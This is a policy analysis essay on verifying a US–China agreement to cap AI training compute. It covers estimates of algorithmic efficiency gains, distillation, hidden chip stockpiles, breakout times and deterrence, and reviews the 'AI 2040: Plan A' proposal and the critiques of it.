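If developers needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model last year and can match it with 10^24 FLOP this year, the gain is threefold. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out that model last year but no longer does.

### How fast the requirement is falling

To measure the trend, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most tests of capability become too easy within a year or two, so every estimate has a wide range.

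For several years the standard estimate was that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later stages such as training a model to reason step by step.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family differ in size but share a training method, so they show how much capability extra computing buys by itself. On this scale, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. The best models also improved by 0.297 a year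 for reasons other than computing, so

yearly gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. Using one LLaMA family at a time gives results from 4 to 20, and the full range is from 1 (no gain) to 50.

A state breaking an agreement may only need to match a capability that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the computing needed to do this falls, by tracking the least that any model had used to reach each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or almost 60-fold on a weighted average. One critic called the method unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. In the comments on the full post, the same critic still forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.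 Part of the measured gain may come from developers tuning their models to the tests.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But it also explains that a tenfold rate is hard to believe, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

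### Whether small projects get the same gains

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

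If that trend continues up to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, the switch to an early form of transformer saved a factor of 352. Developers also learned to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, which again helps large runs most and saved a factor of 3.7. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted saved only a factor of 2.6 between them:

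352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The gain from better algorithms averaged about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. For very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation to runs roughly 100,000 times larger than the LSTM experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may matter more than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the models and text collections of 2019 with those of recent years, and found that better text contributed more to progress than better models. A hidden project could benefit from better text without adding chips.

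| Source | What it estimates | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from known improvements | 2.1-fold, less for small runs |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

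### What the rates mean for hidden chips

Suppose a forbidden capability today requires 100,000 H100e running for a fixed period. After *t* years, the number needed is 100,000 ÷ *g*^*t*, where *g* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The table uses the older threefold estimate and a slower 1.5-fold rate, which some researchers assume for a world with an agreement.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
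|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 66,700 H100e | 29,600 H100e | 13,200 H100e |
| 3-fold | 33,300 H100e | 3,700 H100e | 410 H100e |

Satellites can reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The hardware needed for the forbidden project would shrink to that size in 2.1 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or in 5.7 years if they became 1.5 times as efficient each year.

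Better algorithms can also more than make up for ageing chips. Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100s and half of them failed within five years. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the remaining 5,000 could then train a model that would have taken 38,000 H100s at the start. If efficiency tripled each year, they could do the work of 1.2 million. Under an agreement that forbids a fixed level of capability, a stockpile therefore becomes more dangerous even as it falls behind new chips.

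### Whether progress would slow under an agreement

Rahman assumed the 1.5-fold rate after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty aims to stop progress in algorithms altogether. Rahman thought a partial slowdown was more realistic, reasoning that researchers would have less money, run fewer large experiments and face legal limits on their work.

Some evidence supports a rate this low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP between 2017 and 2025, the computing needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months instead of every 7, a gain of 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers. The calculation uses figures that Gundlach and colleagues have since revised. They put the total gain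 for their smallest training runs at about 76-fold from 2012 to 2023, including rough allowances for better data. Over 11 years, that is about 1.5-fold a year.

But those runs used about 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Developers working just below the limit could test ideas that don't work at tiny scales. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data. A cap on training compute alone might not have slowed that kind of progress much.

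The slowed rate also depends on how fast algorithms are improving today. If annual gains fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hardware a project needs takes 2.7 times longer to halve. If the true rate today is tenfold, the same proportional slowdown would leave gains of 2.3-fold a year. A project that needs 100,000 H100e now would then need about 1,400 after five years, compared with 13,200 at 1.5-fold. Negotiators should therefore treat 1.5-fold as an optimistic case and check whether the agreement would survive threefold gains.

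The rate also affects how long a secret training run can continue before a later one would overtake it. The longest worthwhile run is

*T* = 1 ÷ (ln *a* + ln *h* + ln *s*)

where *a*, *h* and *s* are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, for computing per dollar and for spending. Rahman's assumptions of 1.5, 1.06 and 1.03 give the two years that Parshall allows for finding a hidden site, compared with 4.5 months at today's rates. If an agreement slowed chips and spending that much but algorithms still improved threefold a year, the limit would be about 10 months. A secret project would then need 2.4 times as many chips to perform the same number of operations in time, which would make it easier to find. Faster progress helps inspectors in this one respect, but after a year or so the falling requirement outweighs it.

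### When the gap between projects matters

Better algorithms help everyone who knows about them, including whoever has the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which raises what each actor can achieve. A small hidden project might therefore match last year's most capable models while a larger project builds better ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same improvement.

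If two projects use the same methods and neither adds chips, the smaller one's delay is

delay in years = ln(larger project's computing ÷ smaller project's computing) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

A project with 1% of its rival's computing power would be 11 years behind if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, 4 years behind if they became 3 times as efficient, and 2 years behind if they became 10 times as efficient. The delay could be longer if the best new methods work mainly at large scale.

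Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, although leading American companies have far more computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold each year, a tenfold gap should produce a delay of about two years. Either methods are improving faster than that, or the gap in computing used for individual models is smaller than tenfold, or the followers are learning from the leaders' models.

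The size of the gap matters most when the danger is one side gaining a military or economic advantage. If a hidden project produced a model that could find software flaws, a state with a better model could find and fix them first. But some models would be dangerous even if others had better ones, for example because they could help someone make a biological weapon or because nobody could control them. For those models, the absolute level of capability matters.

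A treaty that caps training also weakens the protection that a gap provides. The performance effect keeps the side with more chips ahead only if that side uses them to train better models, which a cap forbids. If the United States and China both stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a secret project that went further would have the most capable model in the world. An agreement could let a joint project continue beyond the cap to stay ahead of cheaters, but that project's models would need very good security.

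### Getting capability with less training

A state can also avoid much of the training by using models that already exist. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance using 3% of the computing.

Distillation can transfer reasoning ability too. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce training data for several smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and Epoch AI reports how they scored:

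| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Training uses about six operations per parameter per token, so for the largest student

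6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave undeclared, could do this distillation in about 13 hours. The draft sets a stricter limit for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but at 10^23 FLOP it is still more than 100 times what the distillation needs. The calculation leaves out the original training of the Qwen model, which took far more computing. But anyone can download that model, so a cheating state would not have to repeat the training.

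Distillation has limits. The smaller students in the table lost much of their teacher's ability, and distilled models often do worse outside the tests their developers focused on. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also works best for catching up with an existing model. If an agreement kept everyone from training stronger models, a cheater would have no stronger teacher to copy.

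Published models create a similar problem. The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters, and no agreement can recall the copies. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A state that broke an agreement could therefore start from a model close to the frontier at the time of signing. To prevent this, negotiators would have to restrict new releases before the agreement took effect.

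Developers can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first models trained to reason this way improved as much as they would have with ten times as much pretraining. Each answer takes more computing, so a small hidden site could run only a few copies of the model. That might be enough to design a weapon but not to run a large cyber campaign or automate an economy. Limits on training don't cover this route, so inspectors would also need to account for the computing used to run models.

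AI systems may also help find the next improvements. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged code that would normally take very high effort, up from 2% a year earlier. How far such help can speed up research is disputed. Leading companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips could hold back even a large team of AI researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

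Under an agreement, a state could use permitted models in declared data centers, where inspectors already monitor the chips, to look for better algorithms, then use the results at a hidden site. Inspectors who checked those data centers only for large training runs would not notice this research.

### Lowering the limit over time

One remedy is to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. To keep ruling out models that take 10^24 FLOP today, negotiators would have to reduce the threshold after five years to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, or to 4 × 10^21 FLOP if they improve threefold a year. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in three days.

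Existing law has no such schedule. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act allows its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to be changed but has no formula for doing so, and one group of experts recommends raising it to 10^26. Raising the threshold makes sense for a law meant to single out the largest models, but a treaty meant to keep a certain capability out of reach would have to lower its limit.

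If every reduction in the limit needed a new agreement, either side could block it. A safer rule would lower the limit automatically unless both sides agreed to wait. For example, it could fall by a third each year to match a 1.5-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. A technical panel could recommend faster cuts if tests showed that models just under the limit were becoming too capable.

The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall, which is harder to do late because inspectors would have no records of the small clusters that had been exempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that monitoring should either expand over time or cover a large amount of computing from the start. Starting with a broad register costs more and affects more ordinary owners, but it avoids a later round of unverified declarations from newly covered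 owners.

A lower limit also makes it harder to search for hidden sites, which is the part of enforcement that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. The usefulness of a falling limit therefore depends on an accurate count of the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Restricting research and guarding algorithms

Governments could also try to slow improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban some AI research. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary because the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

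Forethought argues that a research ban is less necessary if most algorithmic improvements depend on scale. Under a hard cap on training, developers would never run the large experiments that make such improvements valuable, and might not discover them. The same argument counts against plans that let training runs grow while trying to stop algorithmic progress. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. With today's computing power, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that someone would soon notice.

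The case against a ban is weaker for improvements that come from better data or distillation, because researchers can find many of those with few chips. These improvements are also the hardest to police, because inspectors can count machines, but a small team testing ideas on 16 chips looks like any other group of programmers. A ban would probably slow progress considerably by stopping companies and universities from working openly on more efficient training, though it would do less to stop a government laboratory.

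Limits on publication would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, but they can't remove what researchers already know. Even a partial description can be enough to copy a result. Academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Secrecy would also make the threshold harder to set, because if each side hid its best methods, neither would know how much a hidden cluster could do, and both might set the threshold too high. The two governments could share discoveries with a joint technical body instead, but that would give each of them the methods it needs to cheat.

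Better security at AI companies avoids some of these problems, because it keeps new methods from spreading without stopping anyone from studying them. Companies could limit which employees see the details of a training method, protect model parameters from theft, and offer their strongest models only to customers they have checked, which would also make distillation harder. These measures would most hinder countries and groups that lack leading researchers. The United States and China both have such researchers, and neither could use security to stop the other's laboratories from making the same discoveries on their own. In drafting an agreement, the two countries would therefore have to assume that a hidden project has the best methods available.

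## How complete coverage must be

No inspectorate will find every AI chip, so negotiators have to decide how many can go uncovered, which depends on the agreement's purpose. To prevent every forbidden training run, inspectors must leave fewer chips uncovered than one such run needs, however many chips the world has. To preserve a balance between the United States and China, they must keep any hidden project much smaller than the other side's open ones. To slow the most advanced developers, they can miss more chips, as long as nobody gathers enough of them to catch up too soon.

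### The limits in draft agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four give numerical limits. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a license above 10^25. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would ban them above 10^24, a thousandth of the highest limit.

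Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. Their limit would ban another training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before an agreement takes effect, so models trained at the limit would be more capable than today's, possibly much more so.

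Two of the proposals also cap a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at ten times that. Even at full efficiency, a cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the lower cap and 116 days at the higher one.

### What 0.1% of the world's chips could do

Parshall works out how many H100s a state would need to reach 10^27 FLOP in 740 days, the longest run worth starting under a treaty that slowed AI progress. Parshall assumes that each chip performs about 7.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a fifth fewer than Scher and colleagues assume:

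10^27 ÷ (7.9 × 10^14 × 740 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 20,000 chips

That is 0.1% of the 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The table shows the same calculation for the other limits.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | H100s needed to reach the limit in 740 days | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 0.0001% |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | 200 | 0.001% |
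| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 20,000 | 0.1% |

Inspectors would therefore have to cover more than 99.9% of the stock to rule out a run at the highest limit, and more than 99.9999% at the lowest. The required percentage also rises as the world makes more chips. If the stock is now above 50 million H100e, 20,000 chips are less than 0.04% of it.

These percentages assume that a single project controls all the missing chips and can run them for two years. If inspectors could reliably find a hidden site within six months, the project would need about 80,000 chips to finish in time.

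A violator would also need somewhere to hide the chips. A site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall estimates that only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to disguise that load. Splitting the training run among sites with 2,048 chips each would take about 12 sites.

Much smaller sites could run short of memory, because in the training method Parshall considers, each site keeps a full copy of the model in its chips' memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the project would have to train a smaller model for longer to get the same performance. Parshall calculates that a run equivalent to 10^27 FLOP would then take about 34,000 sites with 16 chips each, compared with about 1,300 sites if memory were unlimited. The 34,000 sites would use about 540,000 chips, or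 2.7% of the 20 million. The limit would do less to stop a government, which could have technicians solder extra memory onto its chips.

### Why the same chips make a poor rival

A hidden project with 20,000 chips could break any of the draft agreements, but it would be tiny compared with the largest open projects. Epoch AI's best guess is that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had less than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. A project with 4 million H100e could do in less than four days what would take the hidden project two years.

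A national project could be larger still. Epoch AI estimates that the United States could assemble about 27 million H100e and perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, the project would pass 10^27 FLOP in eight hours.

An agreement meant to preserve a balance could therefore tolerate 20,000 hidden chips, and perhaps 200,000. But if an agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP, the hidden project could train with a thousand times as much computation as any open one. Inspectors therefore have to cover the chips more completely when an agreement restricts honest developers more tightly.

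### How much time partial coverage buys

For an agreement that only slows the frontier, what matters is how long a hidden project would take to catch up. Suppose the leading developer has 1.3 million H100e, about a third of Epoch AI's figure of 4 million, and stops training better models. The table shows how long a hidden project would need to match the leader's last model, using the formula for the delay between a larger and a smaller project.

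| Uncovered share of 20 million H100e | Hidden chips | Years gained if efficiency triples yearly | Years gained if it rises 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 million | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 3.8 | 10.3 |

Cutting the uncovered share to a tenth of its size adds 2.1 years at the faster rate of algorithmic improvement and 5.7 years at the slower one. Better coverage therefore adds the most time when governments can also slow that improvement. The estimate assumes that the hidden project gains no chips and knows all the best methods.

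Countries outside the agreement can have the same effect as hidden chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is the fullest published plan for an agreement with incomplete coverage. It comes from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

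Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones through customer records and searches for large data centers, and move them all to sites that both sides could audit. The post's author contributed some writing to the plan and so isn't an independent judge of it. The group behind the plan estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is a central estimate, and at the optimistic end of the group's 80% range, only 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring.

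1.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 300,000. A project with that many could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over an hour and 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks. Plan A's expected coverage would therefore not be enough to enforce any of the draft limits. But Plan A doesn't depend on preventing every large training run. It lets open projects keep growing under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two countries would raise together until AI reached the level of top human experts. A hidden project would have to compete with those open projects.

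According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is one reason the plan aims to finish its work on making AI safe within a decade or two. Another is that arms control agreements tend not to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a few scattered machines that inspectors could not find. A longer delay would also prolong exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent.

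Smuggled chips alone could use up the 1.5%. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled into China, equal to 1.5 to 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Unless the true number is at the very bottom of that range, Plan A's estimate holds only if China declares most of those chips or inspectors trace them.

### Whether hidden projects would stay behind

Critics of Plan A worry that a small project could catch up by finding better algorithms. Plan A argues that computing power also drives much of the progress in algorithms. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research and development. Plan A also tries to make progress depend more on adding chips, which inspectors can count, than on new methods, which might leak to the covert project.

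By a rough estimate from the delay formula, a project with 500,000 chips would need 13 years to match the starting capability of a combined effort with 100 million if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, but less than five years if they became three times as efficient. If the project instead had 1.5% of the world's chips, it would need 8.6 years at the slower rate or 3.2 years at the faster one. The claimed delay of more than a decade is therefore plausible only if governments slow algorithmic progress considerably.

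It is disputed how much regulators could slow algorithmic progress. Plan A, released by AI Futures Project, would require companies to publish their research, partly so that they have less to gain from discovering new methods. In the discussion after its release, one commenter doubted that regulators could slow this progress by more than a factor of two, because officials would struggle to tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one. Another commenter said that one of the plan's authors had conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not openness.

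The commenter who doubted the regulators suggested destroying chip factories and many existing chips instead, because rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years and a hidden stockpile would wear out in the meantime. AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one in a world without many other AI chips. By 2040, a secret project using those chips might have made algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be close to automating AI research. The commenter put the chance that spies would find the project first at over 70%, and thought other states would then bomb it. AI Futures Project didn't think the answer was obvious either way.

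### Political durability and unbuilt technology

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the harder problem is keeping both governments in the agreement. Plan A would attract China by offering it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Monitoring can reveal a violation, but it can't give a government a reason to stay once its leaders or its relative power have changed. Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain for their own interests.

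*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related objection that Plan A has a lot of detail about making computing visible to governments but no procedures for deciding what to do with the information. The two countries would need such procedures to agree on when to raise the capability ceiling, for example.

The authors concede much of this. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. They mainly respond by limiting what either side could gain by leaving. Under the plan, China would put data centers in Canada and the United States would put some in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the agreement failed. Friedman thinks this could backfire, because during a false alarm each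 side would have a reason to seize or destroy the other's data centers first.

The technology for monitoring data centers is also not ready, and Astral Codex Ten says it would take one to two years to prepare. But Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, hidden communication channels and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, while the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as limited inspections of civilian data centers and concessions that each side could reverse.

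### Adding the gaps together

A state could combine several sources of uncovered chips. Consider a hypothetical state with a chip industry about the size of China's. When it signs an agreement, it has:

- 100,000 H100e of undeclared legacy chips, all nearly new
- hoarded dies and memory for another 60,000 H100e, which it assembles over the first two years
- factories that make 1 million H100e a year, from which it secretly diverts 1%

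The chips last five years on average and fail in the same pattern that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's chips. The last two columns convert the surviving chips into the number that would have been needed on the day of signing to reach the same capability.

| Years after signing | Legacy chips | Chips from hoarded parts | Diverted new chips | Total (H100e) | Equivalent at signing, 1.5-fold yearly gain | Equivalent at signing, threefold yearly gain |
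|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 140,000 | 210,000 | 420,000 |
| 2 | 98,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 178,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 91,000 | 59,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 | 610,000 | 4.9 million |
| 4 | 75,000 | 57,000 | 39,000 | 171,000 | 870,000 | 14 million |
| 5 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 46,000 | 146,000 | 1.1 million | 35 million |

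The amount of hidden hardware peaks in the third year and then shrinks as the old chips fail, but its usefulness keeps growing. By the fifth year, each of the three sources supplies about a third of the chips.

The starting figures are guesses, so the next table varies them one at a time. Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year in every row except the last. With the starting figures unchanged, the state would have the equivalent of 210,000 H100e after one year and 1.1 million after five.

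| What changes | Range | Equivalent after 1 year (H100e) | Equivalent after 5 years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared legacy chips | 10,000 to 660,000 H100e | 75,000 to 1 million | 770,000 to 3.2 million |
| Hoarded parts | None to 220,000 H100e | 160,000 to 330,000 | 730,000 to 2.1 million |
| Share of new chips diverted | 0.1% to 10% | 200,000 to 340,000 | 790,000 to 4.3 million |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | None to threefold | 140,000 to 420,000 | 150,000 to 35 million |

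In the first year, undeclared legacy chips matter most, so inspectors should concentrate on counting legacy chips accurately. After five years, algorithms matter far more than any source of chips. Diversion from factories is the second most important factor by then, though a state would find it hard to divert 10% of its chip output past inspectors.

For an agreement meant to preserve a balance, the chips matter more than the algorithms, as long as both sides know the same methods.

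Where algorithms matter most, inspectors would also need to check what researchers are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this, grouped by purpose: finding covert projects, monitoring high-risk organizations, checking how declared chips are used, and limiting the spread of knowledge. Its priorities are based on an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks rather than on tests.

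### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time has two parts:

breakout time = time to get the chips running + forbidden FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful speed)

The table applies this to the hypothetical state at the time of signing. The assumptions are that the 100,000 hidden chips are already installed, that the state has also declared 1 million H100e of legacy chips, and that reinstalling chips from storage takes three months. If the declared chips have been destroyed, the state has to make new ones. Its factories would need about five months to turn new wafers into chips that lack the mechanism, and would then supply about 83,000 H100e a month.

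| How the state breaks the agreement | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Covertly, with its hidden chips | 3.5 hours | 4.8 months |
| Openly, with declared chips still in their racks | Less than a day | About 15 days |
| Openly, with declared chips from sealed storage | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Openly, with only newly made chips | 5.1 months | 8.4 months |

Under the lower limit, preparation takes up almost all the breakout time, because training takes at most a few days. Storing or destroying legacy chips then gives other states far more warning than reducing the number of chips would. Under the higher limit, the number of chips matters too. With 10,000 hidden chips instead of 100,000, the covert run would take four years.

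Better algorithms shorten all these times if the agreement forbids a capability instead of a fixed number of operations. After five years, the state's 146,000 hidden chips could reproduce a model that needed 10^27 FLOP to train at signing. This would take 13 days if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, or 10 hours if they improved threefold a year.

China would have more reason than the United States to worry about the other side openly withdrawing from an agreement. The five largest American owners had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If those chips were monitored only from outside and the US government took control of them, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a day. An agreement that left them in their racks would therefore give China almost no warning, even if inspectors had counted them accurately.

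### When cheating pays

Inspectors don't have to be certain of catching a cheater. They need a high enough chance of doing so that cheating isn't worth the risk. Parshall takes the condition from a textbook on verification by Avenhaus and Canty. A state that thinks only of its own advantage will cheat if the expected penalty is smaller than the expected gain:

chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

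Since the two chances add up to 1, cheating pays only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter the state. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90% chance of catching it, and if it is 99 times the penalty, they need 99%. Deterrence depends on how likely the state thinks it is to be caught, so inspectors may want to show some of what they can detect.

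Raising that chance can take fairly few extra inspections. Parshall finds that raising the chance of finding a hidden network from 95% to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many random inspections. By the formula, the 99% chance would deter a state with five times as much to gain, relative to the penalty, than the 95% chance would.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies similar reasoning to monitoring equipment. It argues that even a state with strong hacking abilities would want to keep its cheating secret, so the equipment doesn't have to make every hidden computation impossible. The argument doesn't apply to a state that withdraws openly, because that state has already accepted that others will know.

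The formula also assumes that a state gains nothing if it is caught. That is reasonable when inspectors find the site before training ends, but a state that has already finished its model can copy it and keep it. It then gets the gain whether or not it is caught, and cheating pays if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ penalty

If the gain is larger than the penalty, even the certainty of being caught won't deter the state. Inspectors therefore have to find a violation within the breakout time. They might do so if a hidden run takes 4.8 months, but probably not if it takes 3.5 hours. Under a low limit, deterrence would depend mainly on a penalty larger than the gain, such as the loss of chip imports or an attack on the state's data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their analysis covers detection but not what response would deter violations.

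Nobody can measure the gain, and governments may disagree about whether there is one. In the debate AI Futures Project hosted on Plan A, one commenter expected that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to run a secret project. Another replied that such governments would set a lower limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it.
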